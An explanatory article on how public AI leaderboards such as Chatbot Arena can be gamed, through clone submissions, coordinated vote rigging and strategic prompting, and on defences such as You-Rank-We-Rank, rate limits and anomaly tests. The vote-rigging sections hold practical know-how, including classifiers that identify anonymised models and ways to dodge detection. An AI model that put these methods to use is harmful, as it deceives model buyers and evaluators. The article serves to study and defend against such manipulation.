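Since votes alone can't distinguish a lucky copy from a better model, Hays and colleagues ask the provider. Under their rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, each provider submits a ranking of its own models. The platform fits the scores as usual, then lowers some of them so that no model scores higher than any model its provider ranked above it. In symbols, if a provider lists its models in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, and their fitted scores are R₁, R₂, R₃, the corrected score of the model in place j is

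min(R₁, R₂, …, Rⱼ)

The model that a provider lists first always keeps its fitted score. The others can only stay where they are or fall.

Cohere's two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,069 and 1,052. If Cohere had been required to rank them before the votes came in, it could only have guessed. The scores would have stayed the same if it had listed first the copy that happened to score higher, but otherwise both would have ended up at 1,052.

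| Copy listed first | Best score now | Best score if the platform averaged conflicting scores | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The luckier one | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 |
| The less lucky one | 1,069 | 1,060.5 | 1,052 |
| Average of the two cases | 1,069 | 1,065 | 1,060.5 |

Under You-Rank-We-Rank, Cohere's best score is always that of the copy it listed first. This averages 1,060.5, the same as if Cohere had entered one copy chosen at random. The second copy therefore brings no advantage, and the platform doesn't need to detect that the two are identical.

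The middle column shows why the rule takes the lower score instead of the average. In a similar method for peer review, which the machine learning conference ICML has tried, researchers rank their own papers, and the method averages the scores when reviewers disagree with that ranking. Averaging reduces noise when the set of papers is fixed. On a leaderboard, a second copy that scored high by chance would raise the first copy's score, so clones would still be worth entering.

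### What the rule guarantees

Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, a provider can do almost no better than to enter each of its distinct models once. This holds whatever rankings the providers submit, including wrong ones. Leaving out a weaker model therefore brings almost no benefit, because the provider can list it last, where its score can't lower the others' scores.

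The word "almost" allows for the new-competitor effect, which You-Rank-We-Rank does not remove. The paper says the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. But the limit on the gain in the detailed proof also includes a factor that grows with the number of models, m. That limit is roughly proportional to m^(3/4)/√s, plus a term that shrinks as models are added. For 300 models and 30 votes per pair, m^(3/4)/√s is about 13. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a board of this size unless the unknown constant in front is very small.

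The simulation by Hays and colleagues is the better evidence for real boards. It used the same January snapshot and assumed that providers rank their models correctly. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, clones brought essentially no gain on average, even when a model had five of them. A few models in crowded parts of the ranking still rose by up to about two places.

You-Rank-We-Rank can also make the ranking more accurate, because a provider's knowledge of its own models helps correct noise. If all providers rank their models correctly, the largest error on the board can't increase. Suppose a provider's models have true strengths of 1,460 and 1,450, but the votes put them at 1,448 and 1,462. The rule lowers the second model's score to 1,448, which reduces its error from 12 points to 2.

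But the rule can make individual scores less accurate. If the second model had scored 1,451, the rule would still have lowered it to 1,448, doubling its error from 1 point to 2. Because corrections go only downward, when a provider has many similar models, the ones at the bottom of its list tend to be underrated. If it lists five equally strong models, the fifth gets the lowest of five noisy scores, which is on average 1.16 standard errors too low, or about 7 points with 3,000 votes each. A buyer looking for that model would see a less accurate score so that the provider couldn't profit from copies.

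In the simulations, the ranking as a whole still improved. Hays and colleagues counted how many swaps of neighboring models it would take to turn each estimated ranking into the true one. With correct provider rankings, You-Rank-We-Rank needed fewer swaps on all six boards, often dozens fewer, and its advantage grew as clones were added. They then added random errors to the model strengths behind the providers' rankings. You-Rank-We-Rank stayed ahead until correcting those rankings would have taken about as many swaps as there were models on the board, or around 300.

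### Reasons to submit a false ranking

A provider doesn't always benefit when a leaderboard ranks its models correctly. Suppose it has a closed model with a true strength of 1,405 and an open-weight model with a true strength of 1,400. Neither can win the overall ranking, but the open-weight model could come first among open models, where its strongest rival scores 1,401. If the votes happen to put the closed model at 1,394 and the open-weight model at 1,406, the provider takes first place among open models even though its two models are in the wrong order.

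If the provider ranks its models honestly, the rule lowers the open model to 1,394, and the provider loses first place among open models because of bad luck with a closed model that isn't on that list. Falsely listing the open model first keeps it at 1,406, and the provider loses nothing by doing so because the closed model had no chance of winning anything.

Hays and colleagues prove that the benefit of such a false ranking disappears as votes accumulate, because the stronger model will almost certainly score higher. But they point out that the rule is least necessary when votes are plentiful. A wrong ranking can also do lasting damage under the basic rule. If a provider listed a small model with a score of 1,380 above its flagship with a score of 1,500, the flagship would drop to 1,380 and stay there however many votes it received.

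To prevent this, Hays and colleagues propose a variant that applies the provider's ranking only to models whose confidence intervals overlap. In the last example, the intervals would soon separate and the flagship would return to 1,500. With unlimited votes, this variant produces the correct ranking whatever the providers submit. Its protection against clones is slightly weaker, because there is a small chance that the intervals of two identical models will separate.

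A board of 300 models has 44,850 pairs, and limiting that chance to 5 percent across all of them combined requires intervals about two and a half times as wide as usual. A provider's ranking would therefore still matter for models that most readers would consider clearly different. The closed and open models in the earlier example also have overlapping intervals under this variant, so the provider would still have a reason to list the open one first.

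A different variant removes that reason by correcting scores separately for each list. On the list of open models, only the provider's other open models could lower a score, so the closed model's bad luck would have no effect there. Hays and colleagues prove that under this variant, a provider that enters each model once does best by ranking them truthfully, however few votes there are.

The separate corrections could confuse readers. In the example, the open model would score 1,406 on the open list, above its rival's 1,401, but on the overall list it would score 1,394 and rank below the same rival. The platform would also have to publish every list that matters to providers, such as one for models below a certain price, instead of leaving users to filter the overall ranking themselves.

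### Clones entered one after another

The guarantees apply when all models and rankings are submitted before voting begins. On Arena, providers add models throughout the year, and Hays and colleagues describe how this could defeat their rule. If a provider enters a model and its score is disappointing, the provider can enter a clone and rank it above the original, so the original's score can't lower the clone's. The provider can repeat this until one copy does well.

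Five such attempts, with 3,000 votes each, would give an expected gain of about 7 points, the same as testing five identical variants privately. The only difference is that the failed attempts would be visible.

A platform could refuse to rank a new entry above an older one from the same provider, but that would also hold down models that are really better, as most new models are supposed to be. It could instead keep collecting votes on the winning copy. The new votes would gradually remove the part of its score that came from luck, as they do for a privately tested variant, but too late to affect the launch.

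Arena's existing rules slow the tactic. A listed model must be available to the public for at least 30 days, so each attempt would have to be a real release. But a clone presented as a minor update wouldn't stand out, because providers regularly release updated versions of the same model, and Arena's changelog contains many entries with a date in the name.

### Providers that don't know which model is better

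You-Rank-We-Rank also depends on providers knowing which of their models Arena's voters will prefer. Cohere's experience suggests that this can be difficult. Its two versions of Aya-Vision-32B were close on internal tests, but one scored 1,097 on Arena and the other 1,059. If Cohere had listed the lower-scoring version first, the rule would have cut the other's score by 38 points, enough to drop it below nine other models. The two versions' confidence intervals overlapped, so the variant of the rule that uses those intervals would have done the same until more votes came in.

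Hays and colleagues endorse private testing as long as its votes don't count toward the public score. Such testing would help providers submit correct rankings, but a small company with little testing capacity would still be at a disadvantage against one that tests constantly.

The rule also requires the platform to know who owns each entry. You-Rank-We-Rank compares only models from the same provider, so a provider could avoid the correction by listing a copy under another company's name.

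### Detecting clones from their answers

The most direct defense would be to find copies and refuse to list them. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing providers from submitting many similar models at once. This would work well against a provider that entered ten identical copies of a model, if the platform could recognize them.

Near-identical models are hard to recognize when the platform sees only their answers. Many providers run their models on their own servers and don't share the trained parameters. Hays and colleagues warn that comparing answers might take too much computing or too many samples, and that a provider could change a model slightly to avoid detection. Even with access to the parameters, the platform would have to decide how similar two models must be to count as copies.

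Battle records also do little to help the platform identify clones. Two clones should each win about half of their battles against each other, as should two unrelated models of equal strength. With 100 votes between them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the platform couldn't distinguish a clone from a model that is 35 rating points stronger.

There are also good reasons to list some near-copies on the leaderboard. In July 2026, Arena listed claude-opus-5-high and claude-opus-5-max, two settings of the same Anthropic model, on several boards on the same day. Buyers may want to know whether the higher setting gives better answers. A strict ban on duplicates would remove that comparison, but if the ban were loose, a provider could disguise a clone as a new setting.

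You-Rank-We-Rank makes this distinction unnecessary. Anthropic could list both settings and say which it expected to do better, and readers could still compare the two. In November 2026, six Anthropic models held fifth to tenth place on the text board, with scores from 1,507 down to 1,501. If Anthropic had ranked Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 1,502, above its other five, the three with higher scores would have dropped to 1,502. No other company's model scored between 1,502 and 1,507, so Anthropic would still have held fifth place.

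A platform could also combine detection with You-Rank-We-Rank. It could delete any exact copies it detected, saving the votes they would use under You-Rank-We-Rank alone, and leave doubtful cases to the providers' own rankings.

### Giving close models the same rank

A leaderboard can also make clones less valuable by giving the same rank to models that the votes can't distinguish. Hays and colleagues assume that every model gets its own rank, as in Arena's raw ranking, and note that grouping models would change the incentives.

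Suppose the platform gave joint first place to every model whose confidence interval wasn't entirely below another model's. In the example with ten equal providers, each model would share first place about 98 percent of the time, so a provider would gain almost nothing by entering five copies.

The incentive to enter copies would shift to developers whose models are just outside the top group. If a model's interval usually falls slightly short of the leader's, its developer could gain by entering a second copy, whose interval might overlap the leader's. The reward would be smaller than it is now because the model would share first place instead of holding it alone.

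Arena already calculates the information needed to form such groups and shows it as each model's rank spread. On its overall board in late 2026, the spreads of the top three models all included first place, but Arena still ranked them one, two and three by score. As long as companies and journalists quote the raw rank, the spread does little to reduce the benefit of entering a clone.

Replacing raw ranks with ties would also cause a new problem. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so it is more likely to overlap with the leader's. On one of Arena's smaller boards, the model in eighth place had 2,371 votes and a possible rank anywhere from third to 30th. If its official rank were its best possible one, it would be joint third, and more votes could lower its rank without changing its score. Clones would make this worse by taking votes from every other model and widening all the intervals.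 A leaderboard with joint ranks would therefore need to set a minimum number of votes, or a maximum interval width, for a model to share a place near the top.

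## Adding favorable votes in volume

A provider that tests extra variants or lists extra copies of a model gets more scores from sincere votes and keeps the best one. Someone who wants a model to rank higher can also vote for it repeatedly, regardless of the quality of its answers.

New votes correct a score inflated by luck, because a lucky streak is unlikely to repeat, but they correct for promotional votes only by outnumbering them, and a persistent voter can keep adding more. People with no model to enter, such as fans, investors or gamblers, can also promote one. Unlike a provider entering clones, promoters have to contend with the site picking the pairs and hiding the models' names. Random pairing hinders them much more than hidden names, which offer limited protection because researchers have recognized a chosen model from its answers with more than 95 percent accuracy.

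### Few votes, many battles

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes such an attack needs. The researchers, from Google and four universities, worked with Chatbot Arena's developers and simulated the attack entirely offline, using about 1.7 million of the site's past votes. Their simulated attacker votes for the target model whenever it seems to be in the battle and otherwise doesn't vote. The researchers recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles to see whether the target had moved.

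The study counts votes and interactions separately. An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, including the many that go to two other models and end without a vote.

| Target model | Its existing votes | Move | Added votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
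| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

On a board of 129 models, a given model takes part in 2 of every 129 battles, or about one in 65. That explains nearly all of the gap between the last two columns.

The 3,127 votes that move Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place equal less than 7 percent of the votes it already had. In the earlier example, about six added wins per hundred existing votes raised a score by 20 points, so these votes would raise its score by roughly the same amount. The 206,000 interactions equal 12 percent of all the votes in the record and would take 143 days at one a minute, day and night.

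The number of votes needed to gain a place varies because scores are unevenly spaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needs only 322 votes to reach fourth place but 2,367 to reach third. Models near the bottom need on average 30 percent as many votes as the top models to climb a few places. They have fewer existing votes, so each new vote has more effect, and a win raises a weak model's score more because its predicted chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry fit was low.

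Newly released models are also vulnerable because the site shows them more often to collect votes quickly, so an attacker waits less for the target to appear. If a new model appeared in one battle in ten, the 61 wins from the 1,000-vote example would take about 600 interactions instead of about 4,000.

The researchers also point out that a provider can recognize its own model more easily than a competitor's, which makes it easier to vote its own model up than to vote a rival down. Voting a rival down also helps every model ranked near that rival, while the benefit of upvotes goes only to the provider's model.

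### Votes between two other models

The attacker in that simulation sat out about 64 of every 65 battles. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked how much an attacker could gain by voting in those battles too. They also worked offline, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models.

A vote between two models can change a third model's strength because the Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the strengths together. Suppose model A has battled only model B, and each won half the time. The fit gives them equal strengths. If B then beats model C several times, B's strength rises relative to C's, and A's rises with it.

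On a real leaderboard, A has met most of the other models, and much of this effect cancels out. If A had an even record against both B and C over equally many battles, B's rise and C's fall would cancel exactly and leave A's score unchanged. A's rank could still change if C stood just above A, because C's losses to B might drop it below A.

This second effect probably explains much of the attacker's gain. In 5,000 battles, the target appears about 78 times, and so does each rival just above it. An attacker who votes only in the target's battles gives the target about 78 extra wins. An attacker who also votes against those rivals gives each of them about 78 losses, so the target catches up with them roughly twice as fast. Where many models have similar scores, this can raise the target by many places.

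Min and colleagues compared the two approaches on six models with an average starting rank of 92nd. They assumed the attacker knew which models were in each battle.

| Votes available to the attacker | Places gained by voting only in the target's battles | Places gained by voting in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 21 to 22 |

Even when the simulated site never showed the target at all, 20,000 votes between other models raised it by five or six places.

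Min and colleagues report in their abstract that manipulating "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank. They count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, so their figure is comparable to the 10,000 interactions in the other study, rather than to the 126 votes that moved LLaMA-13B. Their attack therefore needs far fewer interactions.

The figure of hundreds of votes is a best case, though. The averages in the table come to about 1,000 votes per place for the first five places and more after that. Most of the six models also started in the lower half of the board, where moving up a place tends to take fewer votes. When the team repeated the experiment with 22 other models, voting in every battle raised a model about two places on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth. Mistakes in recognizing models also reduce the gain. When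 the models in half of the battles went unrecognized, 20,000 votes raised a model four to six places instead of ten.

Honest votes arriving at the same time offered little protection. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 of them, the target model lost about one of the places it had gained. Spread over 129 models, those votes gave each model only about 1,550 more, compared with the average of 26,000 it already had. Honest votes dilute a campaign effectively only if they outnumber the model's existing votes many times over.

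### How few votes separate the leaders

Both simulations estimate how much work an attacker must do. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead studied how much the top of a ranking depends on particular votes, with no attacker involved, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. They estimated how strongly each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking to check that the order had actually changed.

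Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In the deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th.

Other sets of votes were less sensitive to deletions. Changing the top-ranked model required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes on models that answer questions about images, and 18 of 10,501 votes on models that build web pages. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or almost 3 percent.

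These figures are for deleting votes, and an attacker who adds votes instead may need many more. If a model has a 90 percent chance of beating an opponent, a loss lowers its estimated strength about nine times as much as a win raises it, so deleting one such loss helps it about as much as adding nine wins over the same opponent. Someone running the test can also see all the votes before choosing which to delete, while someone voting on the live site has to take whatever pair comes up.

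Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to added votes. On the same 57,477 votes, their search changed the leader with nine added votes, five deletions or three reversed results. These counts aren't exact minimums, since Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions. Nine added votes were enough even when each had the result the ranking predicted. In that case, the attacker changed the leader only by choosing which models to pair, which Arena's users can't do.

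On the image and web-page boards, the search found no way to change the leader by adding votes, even when it could add up to 5 percent of the total. This result is doubtful because reversing just 25 votes changed the leader on the image board, and reversing a vote amounts to deleting it and adding its opposite. The search may have added each possible result only once, which would leave it few votes to add on a board with few models, whereas an attacker could add the same result many times.

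Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the lower of two neighboring models to pass the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals didn't overlap. This took 13 times as many changes on average. A handful of votes can therefore change which model is listed first, but a reader who checks the rank spread would usually still see that the two models are statistically tied. The votes also have to be well chosen, because 30 changes picked at random barely affected the overall order.

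### Sincere votes on favorable prompts

A promoter may not need dishonest votes. Arena's users write their own prompts, so someone who knows that a model is unusually good at one language or subject can repeatedly submit prompts in that area and vote honestly each time. The extra votes are accurate, but they make the model's specialty a larger share of the prompts used to rank it.

Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. In their set of more than 100,000 Arena votes, they found the language in which each model ranked highest, then added as many as 10,000 battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core climbed from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts. Some models moved after as few as 500 added battles. When they grouped prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language, models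 rose by up to 14 places.

Luck probably inflates these gains, as in the team's test of adding copied models, because the added battles were duplicates of recorded ones. A language needed only 20 battles to qualify, so a few lucky wins in Hungarian could be duplicated hundreds of times. Consistent with this, models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer recorded battles. A real campaign would probably achieve less, unless the model had a large and genuine advantage in its specialty.

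Strategic prompting is also not clearly separate from ordinary use. A company might encourage its Hungarian customers to try Arena simply because it has many of them. These real users would vote sincerely, but the company's model could still rise in the ranking for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its answers in English.

### What the 2025 figures mean today

The simulations from early 2025 used 1.7 million votes. By November 22, 2026, Arena's text ranking had more than 9.2 million votes on 427 models. Fleisig and colleagues tested how the number of votes needed for manipulation changes with the total by shrinking their set of votes to a quarter of its size and, separately, doubling it. Manipulating the same percentage of votes produced the same rise in rank each time, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total.

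On that basis, the campaign that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would now need about 1.1 million interactions instead of 206,000. The average model has 43,000 votes instead of 26,000, so the number of favorable votes needed rises from 3,127 to about 5,100. The attacker also has to wait longer to cast each vote, because a given model would appear in only about one battle in 214. This overstates the wait somewhat, since some of the 427 models no longer take part in battles.

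In the set of 100,000 votes that Fleisig and colleagues used, fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were enough to move a model two or three places. The same share of the votes in today's text ranking would be about 184,000. Arena's coding and search boards are much smaller, and the researchers expect their figures to apply there with little adjustment.

But these averages obscure new models, which matter most commercially and start with no votes even when the site has collected millions on others. The leader in late 2026, for example, had only 4,273 votes and a 4-point lead. A challenger with the same number of votes and an even record would gain 4 points from about 50 added wins. A top model would need slightly more, because it usually wins more than half of its battles and so each extra win adds less to its score.

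Later honest votes would shrink such a gain, as in the 1,000-vote example, but only after the launch. The site's growth has therefore made it much harder to promote an established model but has done little to protect the ranking in the weeks after a launch.

### Evidence of real attempts

None of these studies interfered with the live ranking. The teams behind the two 2025 simulations warned Chatbot Arena's developers in August and September 2024, before publishing. In January 2025, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* included a note from the site that it wasn't aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only mildly reassuring, because any attempts could have gone undetected.

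By then, gamblers already had a motive to manipulate the ranking. Mousterou (2025) noted that month that the betting site Polymarket was using Chatbot Arena's ranking for a market on which company would have the top AI model on January 31. On January 3, bettors gave Google's Gemini an 83 percent chance and ChatGPT 13 percent. Unlike a provider, who wants a rank that will survive months of scrutiny, a bettor needs a model to be first only on the day the market closes. A small number of votes could decide which model is first when two are nearly level.

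An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have used a script to cast favorable votes in volume and then profited from bets on the ranking. People discussing the post put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000. The site's developers replied that a script wouldn't get past their defenses and that an attacker might not notice when the site discarded the votes. They promised a test to show that such an attack fails. Skeptical readers noticed that the developers hadn't said whether they had found and removed this user's votes.

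The claim remains unverified. Winning a bet doesn't prove that the votes changed the result, because the favored model might have come first anyway. To verify it, the developers would have to find the user's votes in their records and recalculate the ranking without them.

The Reddit user also suspected that companies such as Google were doing the same thing. Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, replied that it was not, and that doing so would defeat the purpose of the site. No public evidence shows that any provider has organized votes for its own model on Arena. In the documented cases, providers improved their rank there by choosing which models to test and publish. This takes fewer resources than a voting campaign, and Arena's rules largely permit it.

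## Detecting and limiting coordinated votes

There is no documented case of a provider organizing votes on Arena, so the history of review sites is the best guide to how businesses behave when they can add favorable ratings. Hotels, restaurants and online sellers have long written or bought fake reviews, and economists have found ways to estimate how many.

### Fake praise and fake attacks

Fake reviews are hard to count because good ones look real. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, addressed this problem by comparing hotel reviews on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. If owners were faking reviews, the reviews on the two sites should differ most for the hotels with the most to gain from fakes.

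Independent hotels with small owners fit that description. A company that owns 40 hotels risks trouble for all of them if it is caught posting a fake review that helps only one. In October 2011, the researchers collected reviews of 2,931 American hotels that appeared on both sites. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, of which 37 gave five stars and 30 gave one or two. The researchers estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel next to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than one with no close neighbor.

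Owners therefore seem to have posted about as many fake reviews praising their own hotels as attacking rivals. Each attack moved a hotel's average further, because the typical rating of 3.52 was closer to five stars than to one. Seven extra five-star reviews would raise that average to 3.60, while six extra one-star reviews would lower it to 3.40.

The estimate depends on the two sites' users having the same taste for small independent hotels. If TripAdvisor attracted people who especially liked them, that could explain the extra praise without any fake reviews, but it would not so easily explain the extra complaints about the hotel next door.

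Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose filter had marked about 16 percent of them as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. They were also more likely to receive unfavorable fake reviews when competition increased. Because a filter can mistake an angry customer's review for a competitor's fake, the researchers also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting. Those cases supported the main findings.

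On Yelp, restaurants mostly posted fake praise for themselves when their reputations were weak, and attacked others when they had nearby rivals. A newly listed AI model has few votes, as a new restaurant has few reviews, and its provider has a similar motive to add fake ones. Two models competing for first place resemble neighboring restaurants, except that one dishonest vote in a battle between them helps one model and hurts the other.

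*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) follows roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers offered a refund to anyone who bought a product and gave it five stars. For about 15 percent of the products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, but the rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. Once sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

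Honest reviews eventually lowered these ratings, but the sellers had already made their sales. Amazon was also slow to delete reviews. It removed about 43 percent of the reviews on these products, compared with 23 percent on competing ones, but the typical deleted review had been up for 53 days, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A leaderboard that took as long to remove promotional votes would leave them in place throughout a model's launch.

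Requiring a purchase made fake reviews expensive on Expedia, but it didn't stop the Amazon reviewers, who had all bought the product. On Amazon, it only raised the cost of a fake review to about the price of the product.

### What a voting campaign would cost

Arena's voters don't have to buy anything, so the site has to find other ways to make dishonest votes expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, which estimated how many votes an attacker needs, also has a formula for the cost. If an attack takes N actions and the site allows m actions per account, the cost is

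⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the detector

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of accounts. An action is either a prompt or a vote. The detector is a program that recognizes the target model's answers. To build one, the attacker chooses a prompt, collects 50 answers to it from the target and 50 from other models, and trains a simple classifier on the words in them. Each detector works for only one prompt, but the attacker can use that prompt again and again.

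On a site with no defenses, an attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The researchers put the total at $440, which matches their estimate of $2.20 per prompt for 200 prompts. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, already had Cloudflare bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and some detection of malicious users. In January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots.

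The table applies the formula to two campaigns. One is the simulated attack that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first with 206,000 interactions. The other adds 50 wins to a new model, which could be enough to overcome a 4-point lead. This takes about 500 interactions because the model appears in one battle in ten. The prices of $1 per account and $0.002 per puzzle are illustrative.

| Expense | Established model, 206,000 interactions | New model, 500 interactions |
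|---|---|---|
| Detectors for 200 reusable prompts | $440 | $440 |
| A puzzle for every prompt | $412 | $1 |
| Accounts limited to 100 prompts each | $2,060 | $5 |
| A new prompt and detector every time | $453,200 | $1,100 |

At these prices, puzzles and account limits wouldn't discourage a company that expected a higher rank to bring in customers. Requiring new prompts looks far more effective, because the attacker can't reuse a detector. A site can reject prompts that someone has used before, or give votes on them less weight.

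An attacker may not need a separate detector for each prompt. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart by their answers to 4,000 prompts, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. On new prompts, the classifier identified the right model about 79 percent of the time. The researchers also tested it on three models' answers from the live site, using 30 new prompts from each of two collections. For each model and collection, it was right on 22 to 30 of the 30 prompts. A classifier like this makes more mistakes than a detector built for one prompt, but it takes almost no extra work to use it on another prompt.

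A provider promoting its own model can recognize the model's answers even more easily. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can record every answer it produces and check whether the answer on the screen is among them. The provider can also train the model to leave a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its text. Both methods work on new prompts.

### Bots, logins and rate limits

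Bot protection works best against crude, fast programs. The script that Singh and colleagues used to count private variants started about 150 battles a day on the live site. This shows that a slow program could keep starting battles for weeks, but it doesn't prove that a bot could affect the ranking, because the script's votes weren't meant to count. At that rate, about 46 programs could complete 206,000 interactions in a month.

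Puzzles add little to this protection, because commercial services solve them automatically for a small fee. AI agents that can operate a web browser also make bots harder to spot, because they can write a different prompt for each battle, read both answers and wait before voting, as a person would.

Requiring a login makes each account harder for an attacker to create, since each needs an email address, social media profile or phone number. Most honest users already have these, so they give up only their anonymity by logging in. But without anonymity, people may ask different questions or stop using the site, and either would change what the ranking measures.

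Per-account rate limits work much better if they count prompts instead of votes. In the attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking, the attacker would have needed 32 accounts under a limit of 100 votes per account, but 2,060 under a limit of 100 prompts, because the model was absent from most battles. This advantage disappears if the attacker also votes in battles between other models, as in the attack that Min and colleagues designed, because every prompt then leads to a useful vote.

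Account limits usually apply to a period such as a day, so an attacker can use fewer accounts by taking longer. With a limit of 20 prompts a day per account, 206,000 interactions would take 10,300 accounts one day or 103 accounts a hundred days. A provider promoting an established model could wait that long, but someone betting on which model will be first at the end of the month would need enough accounts to finish by then.

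The cost study suggests basing the limit on honest behavior, such as the number of prompts that the median user sends. That would be harsh, because about half of users send more. A higher limit would spare most of them but allow the attacker to use fewer accounts.

### Looking for unusual voters

A site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. The test proposed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* starts with past votes, which show how likely an honest user is to make each choice. It works as follows:

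1. Multiply the probabilities of an account's choices to get the probability of its whole series of votes.
2. Simulate many honest voters and calculate the same figure for each.
3. Flag the account if fewer than 1 percent of the simulated voters have a series at least as improbable.

An attacker who votes for the target model whenever it appears and clicks at random otherwise is detectable, because random clicks favor weak models over strong ones about half the time and honest users do this much less often.

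The test will also flag about 1 percent of honest users with ordinary tastes, or 1,000 out of every 100,000 accounts. It will flag a larger share of people with unusual needs. Someone who writes in Croatian, for example, may have good reason to consistently prefer a model that most users consider weak.

The votes that matter most to the attacker may not look suspicious. If two models are equally strong, an honest user is equally likely to choose either, so every series of votes of the same length between them has the same probability. Under this test, an account that chose the target in all 50 votes would look no more suspicious than one that chose it in 25. If the target usually wins, voting for it every time makes the account look even more normal.

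An attacker can therefore avoid detection by voting normally when the target is absent. In the study's simulation, an attacker who followed the public ranking in those battles easily passed the test. Min and colleagues found much the same for an attacker who voted strategically in every battle. When the attacker replaced about 20 percent of these votes with ordinary ones, the test detected the attacker only 20 percent of the time, and more than 85 percent of the gain in rank remained. Another version of the attack, in which the attacker chose votes using only the public scores, was hard to detect even without adding ordinary votes.

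The cost study proposes publishing slightly wrong scores to catch attackers who base their votes on the public ranking. These attackers would cast votes that honest users wouldn't, which the test can detect. More noise improves detection but moves the published ranks further from the true ones. Near the top of Arena's leaderboard, where models are about three points apart, an error of ten points could move a model several places, a larger distortion than many of the campaigns the noise is meant to prevent would cause. An attacker could also avoid detection by reading the answers and voting honestly whenever the target model wasn't present.

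Min and colleagues tried a simpler rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice, including skipping, many times in a row. An attacker who votes only for the target has to skip nearly every battle. On a board of 129 models, there is about a 21 percent chance that the target won't appear in the next 100 battles. When the researchers suspended accounts after 100 identical choices and discarded each account's next 200 votes, the attacker lost 80 percent of its gain. But the rule could also suspend people who use the site as a free chatbot and rarely vote, and an attacker can get around it by occasionally voting between two other models.

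### Discarding unlikely votes

Testing individual accounts works poorly when an attacker spreads its votes over many accounts. Min and colleagues also tried filtering the votes themselves, regardless of who cast them. Their filter removes a vote for the weaker model if the existing scores put the stronger model's chance of winning above a set threshold.

With that threshold at 70 percent, 20,000 votes cast strategically in every battle raised the target six or seven places instead of about ten. An attacker who voted only in the target's battles gained three places instead of five. These were the largest reductions from any threshold tested, but the more efficient attack, voting in every battle, still achieved most of its original gain.

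The filter would also discard many honest votes. Suppose honest voters prefer model A to model B 75 percent of the time. The filter would discard every vote for B, giving A a perfect record against B, and the fitted scores would then exaggerate A's lead. A model whose initial score was too low would also have trouble recovering, because the filter would discard its wins over much higher-ranked models.

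The filter would also do nothing among closely ranked models, where a few votes matter most. A 70 percent chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 147 points on Arena's scale. The top 20 models were all within 56 points of one another in March 2026, so the filter wouldn't have removed any votes between them.

### From votes to accounts

A site can accept that some dishonest votes will get through and limit how much each account can affect the result. If an account's votes can count for no more than ten votes on any one model, casting thousands of votes from one account is pointless, and the attacker's main expense becomes accounts.

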